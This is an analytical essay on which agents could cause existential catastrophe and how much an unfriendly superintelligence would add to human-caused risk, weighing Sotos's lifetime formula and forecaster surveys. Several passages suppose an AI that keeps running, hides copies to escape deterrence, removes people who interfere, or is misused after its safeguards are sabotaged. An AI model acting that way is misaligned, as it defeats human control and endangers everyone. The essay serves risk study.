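| Persistence after a failed attempt | High if any copy survives (I) | Low; most attackers die or go to prison (I) | Low for one person, higher for a movement (I) | Depends on whether the group survives (I) | High until the regime falls (I) |
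| Typical outcome | Extinction or stagnation (T) | Extinction or stagnation (T) | Extinction or stagnation (T) | Mainly stagnation (T) | Stagnation (T) |

The need for helpers may have been humanity's main protection against the people in the table. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that a lone person would find it much harder than a group to cause harm on this scale, and that most members of a group would have to share the motive. If one person in a million wanted everyone dead, there would be about 8,000 such people, but a laboratory team of five would almost never consist entirely of them by chance, so an ideology would have to bring them together.

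Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three of the most plausible kinds of ideology that might lead people to cause a catastrophe. One holds that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, and another that humanity must die out so that other species can flourish. The third is a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the view that the aim of ethics is to reduce suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that this view seems to recommend killing everyone painlessly, since the dead do not suffer. No known violent group has explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism.

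A machine might not need an ideology to recruit helpers. Copies of the same system would probably share its goals, and it could deceive or pay people who did not share them.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, because the skill and resources required are far beyond a typical group. Writing in 2023, they allowed that AI might lower these barriers considerably. Their conclusion is therefore less reassuring about terrorists with very capable software than about those without it.

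It is harder to judge whether deterrence would work on a machine than on a person. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a rogue AI would have different motives from people and might be impossible to deter or threaten. But if instrumental convergence is right, a machine would try to keep running and keep its resources, so it would have something to lose. The Columbine killers planned to die, so no threat of punishment could have stopped them. A machine might be easier to deter, as long as people could find and damage it. The threat would no longer be credible once the machine had hidden copies or powerful defences.

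Security agencies would also have to look for different signs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that their methods assume an adversary with human motives, speed and limits, and that an AI agent outside human control would fit none of these assumptions. Police sometimes catch a lone attacker because he has published a manifesto or told a friend. A machine might tell nobody, but it would still need computers and electricity, and probably money. The paper also cautions that calling AI systems "threat actors" can mislead, because they do not have intentions the way people do.

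An agent's goal also affects which tool it would choose. Torres suggests that a negative utilitarian would want a weapon that left no survivors to suffer, such as self-copying nanobots, if anyone could build them. Someone like Kaczynski would be more likely to choose a pathogen or nuclear weapons, which could wreck the economy without killing everyone. RISE, a radical environmental group that hoped to repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened people, would have needed to keep the planet habitable. A machine would avoid weapons that cut off its own electricity, but it might have no reason to protect the climate.

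### Accidents

The two conditions do not protect against accidents, since a person can cause one without wanting any harm. Torres's examples come mainly from laboratories. In one, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with H5N1 bird flu, which had killed 386 people since 2003, but no outbreak followed.

Torres also suggests that the 2009 swine flu pandemic may have started with a virus that escaped from a Russian laboratory in the 1970s. This is doubtful, because the 2009 virus came from pigs. A laboratory accident or a vaccine trial is a much better explanation for the 1977 outbreak, when a flu strain almost identical to one from around 1950 reappeared. That outbreak spread around the world but was fairly mild.

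The Bulletin essay uses a calculation to show how small risks add up. Suppose that the world has 10 billion people and only 500 of them have a doomsday button. If each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident, and the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 99.3%

So civilisation would almost certainly end within ten years, even though each person was 99% likely to avoid the mistake. With 50 button-holders instead of 500, the risk would still be about 39% per decade. Each of the 500 would have to be about 500 times less likely to cause an accident, or one in 50,000 per decade, to bring the total risk down to 1%.

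The arithmetic is right, but Torres chose the 1% for illustration, and the calculation assumes that a single mistake destroys everything. No known laboratory accident has come close to that. To cause a catastrophe on that scale, a leaked pathogen would have to infect someone, spread faster than health officials could contain it, and kill an extraordinary share of the people it reached. The calculation is a good reason to keep a technology that dangerous from spreading if it ever exists, but it is not evidence that such a technology will exist.

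However, access could spread widely. Torres used a projection of 9.3 billion people for 2050 and worried about hobbyists with home laboratories. If one person in 100,000 had a laboratory that could make a dangerous pathogen, 93,000 people would have one, most of them with less training and supervision than the government scientists who already make mistakes.

An agent who intends a limited attack could also cause a much worse disaster by mistake. A doomsday cult might accidentally release its pathogen while preparing for the chosen day. A state that would not press a doomsday button might, in trying to win a war, misjudge how many nuclear weapons it could use without causing a nuclear winter.

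The Bulletin essay mentions studies that link higher general intelligence to fewer accidents. Those findings are hard to reconcile with Torres's other claim that a superintelligence might be no better at avoiding mistakes.

### People who use AI, or build a hostile one

The most dangerous agent might be a person with an obedient machine, although the table treats people and machines as separate agents. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma. If developers build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people across most tasks, and fail to align it, it might take control from humanity. If they align it fully with human goals, it will pursue those goals even when the people directing it are thoughtless or malicious. The paper calls it plausible that nobody could be trusted with that much power.

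An obedient superintelligence would remove several of the obstacles in the table. A lone attacker would have expert skill and need fewer human helpers, so it would no longer matter that few people share an omnicidal ideology. A dictator would depend less on officials. If machines had run Germany's railways and power stations in 1945, Hitler might not have needed Speer to carry out his order to destroy them.

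The dilemma is less severe if a system can be aligned with something other than its user's wishes. A developer could train it to refuse requests for mass murder, no matter who makes them. Someone would still have to decide what it should refuse, and someone who stole the system might be able to remove the training.

Someone could also build a hostile machine on purpose. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that terrorists could ignore advice on making AI safe and build a superintelligence without safeguards. How likely this is depends on what building one would require. If it took a huge data centre and rare skills, an outside group would have little chance, and the main danger would be a radicalised employee who already had access. If it took only a laptop and access to rented computers, many more people could try. The largest AI systems of 2026 need enormous data centres, so for now a radicalised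 employee is the more realistic danger.

A terrorist might cause the same result without building anything, by sabotaging the safeguards on someone else's system. Kallenborn and Ackerman call an attack on protective measures an "existential spoiler". Such an attack takes less skill than creating a weapon, but it works only if the danger is already close. Governments might also remove the safeguards. After a major attack, a frightened state might rush to release a superintelligence to hunt down the terrorists, and the superintelligence might be far more dangerous than the terrorists.

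States may also be the most likely to have such systems built. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), states that want more international influence will probably be responsible for the most powerful AI, and states that do not put power first will probably lose influence to those that do. The paper argues that this might create a risk of catastrophe even if the AI is aligned. The danger would then come from the AI and the state directing it together, a combination that Torres's table does not include.

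*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) offers a scheme that handles these mixtures more easily. It covers only events that involve AI and kill all or almost all people. An event is unintentional if nobody intended to kill. Otherwise, the scheme classifies it by whether the intent belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. An event that fits several categories goes into the first one that applies.

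Under this rule, if a terrorist built a machine to kill everyone, the deaths would be attributed to the terrorist, not the AI. If an indifferent superintelligence killed people to stop them interfering, the AI would have intended the deaths, but they would be unintentional if its factories made the planet too hot to live on. Torres puts both cases under superintelligence, although they might call for different precautions.

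Critch and Tsimerman also include institutions such as companies, which Torres leaves out. In one of their scenarios, robotics companies grow powerful enough to defend themselves and fight their own governments. One company secretly makes a pathogen and a vaccine, then releases the pathogen after a government attack and offers the vaccine in return for its employees' safety. The negotiation fails and most people die. The company never wanted to kill everyone, so it would not have pressed the button in Torres's doomsday-button test.

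These scenarios are stories without probabilities, written to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask how it could happen. They help find gaps in a classification but are much less useful for deciding which agent is the most dangerous.

### Does the list leave out the most dangerous people?

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, would emphasize companies and powerful governments. In an interview quoted in Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he says nuclear weapons, climate change and AI come from "a very small number of secretive, highly wealthy, powerful groups". He names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, and calls such groups "agents of doom". According to ZME Science's *Self-termination is most likely*, he reached his views after studying more than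 400 societal collapses spanning 5,000 years.

The doomsday button test would not identify these groups, because their directors do not want to die or kill everyone and so would not press the button. Some of them still help to build technologies that could kill everyone. Torres's category of rogue states also leaves out most of the countries with large nuclear arsenals. The United States and Russia hold most of the world's warheads, and a war between them would be catastrophic even if neither was a rogue state. *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that ordinary people have no influence over whether India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war, because very few groups have the power to decide such things.

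Kemp is persuasive about who creates the dangers, but he may understate everyone else's involvement. Billions of people buy fuel, and many voters support nuclear weapons. Even if he is right, Torres's agents still matter. A company that sells a dangerous technology and an attacker who uses it can both be responsible, and stopping either might prevent the catastrophe.

Torres accepted much of this in a 2023 reassessment of the typology, which brings in Kemp's agents of doom and separates an agent's aim from its motive. Torres regards the two as largely independent, so people with the same beliefs can want different things. Lee and Kaczynski were both radical environmentalists who hated what industrial society had done to nature, but Lee wanted people to stop having children and Kaczynski wanted the industrial system to fall.

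Torres's four aims, which range from mass killing to extinction, are less helpful for describing a superintelligence. An indifferent machine might do any of these things, but none would be its ultimate aim.

Bostrom takes a different approach and does not try to identify the attackers. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in important ways. The present world has three features that Bostrom thinks make it vulnerable:

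- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most unpopular crimes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few of them, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's main example is a world of "easy nukes". Making a real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because scientists elsewhere would have discovered it. Banning glass or batteries would also have been difficult. Even if only a tiny fraction of people had wanted to use the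 method, they could have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom's apocalyptic residual overlaps with Torres's human types, but his argument does not depend on whether its members are ecoterrorists or cultists. He expects any large enough population to include some people willing to do almost anything. He also sets a lower threshold than existential catastrophe, counting events from which survivors might recover. An event qualifies if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

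An obedient superintelligence that anyone could use might itself give people who want to cause a disaster the means to do so, since it could tell each of them how and arrange much of the work. An unfriendly superintelligence could cause one even if no such people existed.

*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, objects that no one has yet produced a data series showing individuals or small groups becoming able to do more damage over time, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computers. It also warns that very unlikely, extreme cases can be a poor guide to policy.

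Kallenborn and Ackerman give examples of biology becoming easier. In 2017 a small company had the horsepox virus synthesised, and student teams now do work that only advanced laboratories could do several years earlier. But these examples don't show a trend in deaths. Hanson's point is strongest against people who claim the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker against Bostrom's hypothesis, because a single discovery could make mass destruction easy without any earlier trend.

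The number of willing attackers may also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković criticises Bostrom for saying little about who is in the apocalyptic residual and warns against treating it as a fixed group. He argues that totalitarian rule drives many of its members to extremism. His example is Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and years later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Although a novel can make a motive believable, it is not evidence of how many people totalitarianism turns into attackers. Some real attackers, including Asahara and the Columbine killers, grew up in democracies.

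Torres expects environmental damage and rapid technological change to produce more ecoterrorists and apocalyptic groups. *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that most research on AI and terrorism treats AI as an instrument, but that AI could also create the conditions in which political violence has historically begun, partly by transforming the labour market. If so, counting today's extremists would underestimate how many people might want to use a powerful AI system to attack the society that built it.

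## How much risk does it add to the risk people already pose?

An unfriendly superintelligence would appear in a world where some people may already be able to end civilisation. Sotos argues that it would therefore add little to the danger, using a formula for how long a civilisation is likely to last. But the answer his method gives depends mostly on how dangerous people already are, which nobody has measured.

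### People with specialised software

Sotos calls a program that far exceeds people in only one or a few domains a "savant". A pocket calculator is one, and so is a program that predicts how proteins fold. He argues that people with software of this kind will reach the same weapons before a superintelligence does:

1. A superintelligence has to excel in virtually every domain, including biotechnology.
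2. So software that excels in biotechnology alone will exist before a superintelligence does.
3. Some people are already willing to use such software to do enormous harm.
4. So people will be able to threaten civilisation with engineered plagues before a superintelligence can.

People can already start a nuclear war, change the climate or attack the computer systems that civilisation relies on. Sotos assumes that they could also build dangerous nanotechnology and killer robots without help from a superintelligence. Of the threats he lists, only "new inventions" would require one.

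The second step is less certain than it looks. A system might become good at biology and everything else at the same time, and general language models already help beginners with biology tasks on a computer. Even if specialised software came first, it would not necessarily pose the larger risk. Suppose it arrived two years before a superintelligence. The chance that people would end civilisation in that time would be about 0.6% if the risk were 0.3% per year, and about 30% if it were 16% per year. Sotos accepts that nobody knows how long this period will last.

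### The median lifetime of a civilisation

The formula comes from an earlier paper on why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) suggested that such civilisations might destroy themselves once enough of their members had the means to do so.

Suppose that *N* agents could each end civilisation, and that each has the same chance *P* of doing so in any given year. The chance that one agent does not do it in a year is 1 − *P*. If the agents act independently, the chance that none of them does it in *y* years is

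(1 − *P*)<sup>*Ny*</sup>

The median lifetime is the number of years after which this chance has fallen to 50%. Setting the expression equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives *Ny* ln(1 − *P*) = ln(0.5), so

median lifetime = ln(0.5) / (*N* ln(1 − *P*))

If *N* people are able to end civilisation and each has a small chance *P* per year of doing it, civilisation's median lifetime in years is roughly 0.7 divided by *NP*. Sotos imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one in a million chance per year of doing it, which gives a median lifetime of 231 years. Torres used the same kind of arithmetic for people who might press a doomsday button by accident.

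Civilisation would have a 5% chance of ending within about 17 years and a 1% chance within just over three, even though the median survival time would be 231 years. If the number of capable people grew by 2% a year, the median would drop to about 86 years.

Sotos then adds a superintelligence that is exactly as dangerous as one of the biologists. Going from 3,000 agents to 3,001 shortens the median lifetime by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median lifetime is only 23 years, and one more agent shortens it by less than seven hours. The loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of agents, which is why Sotos thinks the world's first superintelligence might matter no more than one more biologist.

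Much of this effect comes from measuring the danger in lost lifetime. An extra agent adds about one in a million to the yearly risk whether there are 3,000 others or 30,000. With 30,000, it shortens the civilisation's expected lifetime by less because that lifetime is already shorter.

### The ceiling effect

Sotos also points out that a probability cannot exceed 100%. If people alone had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, an unfriendly superintelligence could add at most one percentage point to that risk. He calls this a ceiling effect.

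The risk that an unfriendly superintelligence adds can't exceed the chance that civilisation would otherwise survive. This limit only matters if people would probably destroy civilisation anyway. If they had a 5% chance of doing so within 20 years, a superintelligence could add up to 95 percentage points to the risk over that period.

### A more dangerous machine

A superintelligence may well be more dangerous than one biologist, and Sotos allows for this. As long as no agent's yearly chance exceeds about 10%, he can count an agent that is *k* times as dangerous as the others as *k* agents. A machine 100 times as dangerous as a biologist counts as 100 biologists. Adding it cuts the median lifetime from 231 years to about 224, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event".

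Sotos then considers a much more dangerous machine. A 2008 survey put the chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100 at 5%, or about 0.056% a year if spread evenly over 92 years. Sotos gives his machine a 5% chance every year, about 90 times as much, which makes it as dangerous as 50,000 of his biologists. He argues that 50,000 people able to end civilisation are a nearer and more likely prospect than software whose goal is to kill everyone.

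That reply is a forecast about biology, and the formula provides no support for it. The table shows the effect of adding the same machine to 3,000 capable people and to 180,000, a number Sotos uses later in his paper.

| | 3,000 people | 180,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Median lifetime without the machine | 231 years | 3.8 years |
| Median lifetime with the machine | About 13 years | About 3 years |
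| Machine's share of the yearly risk | About 94% | About 22% |
| Chance that civilisation ends within 20 years, without the machine | 6% | 97% |
| Chance that civilisation ends within 20 years, with the machine | 66% | 99% |

In Sotos's main example, the machine cuts civilisation's 231 years to 13. Its effect looks unimportant only if people are about to destroy civilisation without it. Even then, it raises the annual risk from about 16% to 21%.

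The 5% a year is as much a guess as anything else in the calculation. The survey figure behind it allowed for the possibility that nobody would build a superintelligence by 2100, but the formula requires the risk from one that already exists. An unfriendly machine that could run without people and had a reason to remove them might pose a risk far higher than 5% a year.

### How dangerous are people?

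Sotos arrived at 180,000 by searching PubMed, a database of medical research. He found about 1.6 million author names on articles about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015, and about 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more. He used that count to estimate how many people could exploit a civilisation-ending genetic technique if somebody discovered one.

Writing five articles about genetics is very different from being able to make and release such a weapon. Sotos was more cautious in the earlier paper. He called the count a maximum, because some authors publish under more than one name, and said that far fewer people were engineering organisms. He required an agent to be able to both make and deliver the weapon, and by that standard he put the number on Earth at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

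In the later paper, Sotos also considers whether money might be the real obstacle. If the weapon cost $1 billion, 2,755 people and families could have afforded it in 2021. If each had a one in a million chance per year of ending civilisation with it, civilisation's median lifetime would be 251 years. If just one of them had a 15% chance per year, it would fall to 4.2 years. This example works against his main argument, because it shows that a single determined agent, which could be a superintelligence, can add more risk than thousands of fairly harmless ones.

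The one-in-a-million figure is also a guess. Sotos thinks it is probably too low, because it has to cover accidents and folly as well as malice. But with 180,000 people it cannot be much higher. At one in 100,000, civilisation's median lifetime would be less than five months, and it would have had about a one in 15,000 chance of lasting from August 2021, when Sotos finished the paper, until December 2026. At one in 100 million, the 180,000 people would add about 0.18% to the yearly risk, and the machine would account for about 97% of the total.

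Even at one in a million, the larger figure fits recent history rather badly. If 180,000 people had each posed that risk since August 2021, civilisation would have had about a 38% chance of surviving until December 2026. With 3,000 people, the chance would have been about 98%. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely in 2021 should now give the larger one a probability of about 28%. The larger figure fits even worse if these people already had the ability when Sotos's count ended in 2015, because the chance of surviving the 11 years since then would be only about 14%.

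Survival for a few years cannot settle the question, because events with a 38% chance often happen. It is also weaker evidence about extinction than about collapse, because extinction would leave nobody to record it. A new laboratory method could also suddenly increase the number of capable people, even if there are few now.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that agents act independently, but anything that affects all of them at once can change the result greatly. Sotos supposes that some genetic sequence codes for a microbe able to end civilisation, and says that nobody can reject the possibility, but it is far from certain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no such microbe can exist. Then civilisation has at least a 50% chance of surviving biological attack indefinitely, even if 180,000 people keep trying, and an unfriendly superintelligence could still reduce that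 chance.

Sotos discusses uncertainty about *P* and says that letting it vary around an average would make survival less likely. This is true if some agents are more dangerous than others. But if the uncertainty is about whether the whole group is dangerous, it makes survival more likely, because in some possible worlds nobody can do much harm.

A superintelligence could also change the risk that people pose. If it told anyone who asked how to end civilisation, more people would be able to do it, and it might persuade some of them to try. It might instead disarm them, to protect its owners or to remove potential rivals. Counting it as one more independent agent leaves out these effects. It is also unclear how to count a machine with a million copies. The copies might all share the same goal and the same flaw, and so behave more like one agent, but disabling one would not stop the others.

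The formula gives every agent the same yearly chance. For biologists, one in a million is an average over people who will almost certainly never try, but a machine's chance might be close to zero while it still needed people and rise sharply once it no longer did. If that chance reached 100% in some year, the formula would give a median lifetime of zero, however many biologists there were. Sotos notes the same result for any agent who acquires the weapon in order to use it.

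A superintelligence could also make tools that people could not. Sotos thinks it might not need them, but only because people have left existing technologies poorly protected. If vaccines and laboratory controls made engineered plagues much less dangerous, people would pose less risk, and any weapon that only a superintelligence could devise would make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

The formula also counts any collapse as the end, even if survivors later rebuild. Sotos uses "collapse" to mean a profound loss of technology, such as losing the ability to communicate with other stars. A temporary collapse is not an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. Suppose only one in ten collapses caused by people would be permanent, compared with nine in ten caused by a machine that could stop survivors from rebuilding. Even with 180,000 capable people, the machine's share of the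 existential risk would then be about 72%, not 22%. These fractions are invented, but collapses caused by a machine do seem more likely to be permanent, because a human attacker usually dies or loses interest and a machine might do neither.

### What forecasters expect

Researchers have also asked people how likely a catastrophe is and what would cause it. The answers are opinions, but they allow a rough check on whether other people expect a machine to add so little to the risk from human attackers.

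Anders Sandberg and Bostrom conducted the 2008 survey that Sotos used, questioning participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance that the worst engineered pandemic would. Participants thought a pandemic was more likely than AI to kill a billion people (10% versus 5%). They apparently expected that an AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

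In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in six overall. Existential catastrophe includes a collapse from which people never recover, as well as extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents the total as the probability of extinction by 2100, which is a narrower claim. If Ord's risks are independent, everything other than AI adds up to about 7% over the century, the same risk that roughly 770 of Sotos's biologists would pose.

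The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared causes in more detail. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. There were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The table gives each group's median probabilities up to 2100.

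| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Both groups thought AI more dangerous than engineered pathogens, the reverse of Sotos's ranking. The experts' 20% for all causes works out at about 0.29% a year, almost exactly the risk from Sotos's 3,000 biologists. If 180,000 people each had a one in a million chance per year of destroying civilisation, it would have less than a one in a million chance of reaching 2100, far lower than any group in the tournament believed.

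Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but AI was the most likely cause of extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. The experts' estimates fit this explanation. They thought extinction was 25% as likely as catastrophe for AI, but only about 7% as likely as catastrophe for nuclear war.

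### Why the forecasts differ so much

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament in which experts put the chance of AI causing extinction about eight times as high as superforecasters did. The tournament rewarded its 169 participants for persuading one another, but their views barely converged after months of debate, and they disagreed most about AI.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe before 2100, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a lasting collapse in population or economic output. This excludes an AI taking permanent control of a large and prosperous population, so the figures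 omit part of the risk in dispute.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. According to You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the levels of performance that AI later reached on several benchmarks. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Their low estimates of AI risk therefore deserve less trust if they rested on an expectation of slow progress. But a forecaster could have been wrong about the speed of progress and still right that people would keep capable systems under control.

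Surveys of AI researchers have asked about a broader outcome. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked some of the researchers in its survey how likely it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities.

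Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking this kind of question promotes the idea that AI might wipe people out. Wording does affect the answers in these surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median dates for advanced AI moved by more than 69 years when the question described it differently. AI Impacts' *FAQ* partly answers the objection by explaining that it randomly assigned several versions of the extinction question, each of which produced a median of 5% or 10%. But every version asked about an outcome this severe, so comparing them cannot show whether raising the subject influenced the answers.

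AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18%, with 1,489 people answering this question. Only about one in ten of the researchers approached replied to the survey, so the increase might partly reflect who chose to take part. The answers also predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced AI, though a researcher could support that policy while thinking catastrophe fairly unlikely.

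Self-selected groups tend to give higher estimates. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's median estimate was about 50%. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares human survival to a coin toss, but the interviewers approached people through their own contacts. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). People like Irving and Hubinger know the systems well, but they may have gone into safety work because they were already worried.

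Some of the disagreement comes from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes two camps in that survey. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool give low probabilities of catastrophe, and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent give high ones. This is close to Torres's distinction between tools and agents, so a good part of the dispute over probabilities may be about what kind of thing developers are building.

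*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. The models had probably learned from published expert surveys, among other things, so their agreement adds very little evidence beyond those surveys.

### The newest comparison of causes

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel considered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts'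 median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

This is more useful than a single probability because it separates how dangerous advanced AI is from how soon it will arrive. With rapid progress, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus implied a similar share in March 2026, when they gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three percentage points from AI.

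All of these totals are far below Sotos's ceiling. If other causes had a 5% chance of producing a catastrophe by 2100, there would be a 95% chance that they didn't, so a machine would add almost as much risk as it would if those causes did not exist.

The panel's answers about smaller disasters make the gap between experts and superforecasters harder to explain. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The superforecasters evidently expected serious harm from AI. Superforecasters' lower estimates in the 2022 tournament may reflect doubt that such harm would grow to kill a tenth of humanity, though the panel and the tournament may not have included the same people.

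### The attribution problem

If a superintelligence released an engineered plague, a survey could count the deaths under either AI or biotechnology. This choice can greatly change the estimated risk from AI, even though the overall risk of death stays the same.

Suppose engineered plagues would have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe this century in a world without advanced AI, and a 10% chance in a world with it. Suppose also that, of those 10 percentage points, three come from people working without AI, four from people using it as a tool, and three from an unfriendly superintelligence acting on its own plan. AI's contribution is then four points if we count the increase in total risk, seven if we count all the risk that involves AI, and three if we count only the risk from the superintelligence.

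| Question | Risk from AI |
|---|---|
| What killed people? | None, since the pathogen accounts for all ten points |
| Who decided to release it? | Three points |
| Was AI involved? | Seven points |
| How much higher is the total than it would have been without AI? | Four points |

AI is involved in seven points of risk but adds only four, because some of the people who used it would have succeeded without it. Sotos's argument is strongest here. If people would soon have made the same plague by other means, AI has added little risk, even if it made the plague.

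The forecasters on the 2026 panel ran into this problem. Those who attributed a large share of the total risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. Two people could therefore agree about what was likely to happen and still attribute very different shares of the risk to AI. The AI Impacts question is similarly ambiguous, because "future AI advances" might cause extinction through an unfriendly AI or through a terrorist using an obedient one.

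Adding up the answers can also mislead, because the categories overlap. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, with dangerous capabilities listed separately from weapons and cyberattacks. According to *New paper*, a summary of the study, the experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds if present trends continued. If these were 18 independent risks of 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But an AI that used its dangerous capabilities to carry out a cyberattack might count under several headings, so the true total could be far lower. The study also counted a million deaths or $100 billion of losses as a catastrophe, a much lower threshold than the others used.

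Critch and Tsimerman's rule of putting each event into the first category that applies would prevent this double counting, but it would not show how much risk AI adds. That requires comparing the total risk with and without AI. The 2026 panel comes closest to this comparison. If AI's 2% in the slow scenario is about 30% of the total, that total is roughly 7%, compared with 15% when progress is rapid. These figures suggest that most of the extra AI risk adds to the other dangers rather than replacing them. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different answers, and even the slow scenario contains a good deal of AI. A better survey would have respondents estimate the total risk in each scenario, then answer separately who would cause the catastrophe and what would kill people.

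## Should protection aim at the agent or at the technologies?

If a catastrophe requires an agent to use a powerful tool, people can try to prevent it by guarding the tool, by making the agent safe or never building it, or by keeping the two apart. Money and political attention are limited, so even someone who favours all three has to decide where to start.

### Guarding the technologies

Sotos recommends assuming the worst about whatever intelligence might misuse a technology, and focusing on how much damage the technology could do. A superintelligence with Stalin's aims would then have less power to carry them out, just as Stalin would have had less power in Switzerland than in the Soviet Union.

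This approach is worth taking whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. If a government dismantles a warhead, a terrorist cannot steal it, a president cannot launch it by mistake and a machine cannot take control of it. Sotos also rejects quickly building a benevolent superintelligence to protect humanity from all other threats, which he compares to building God.

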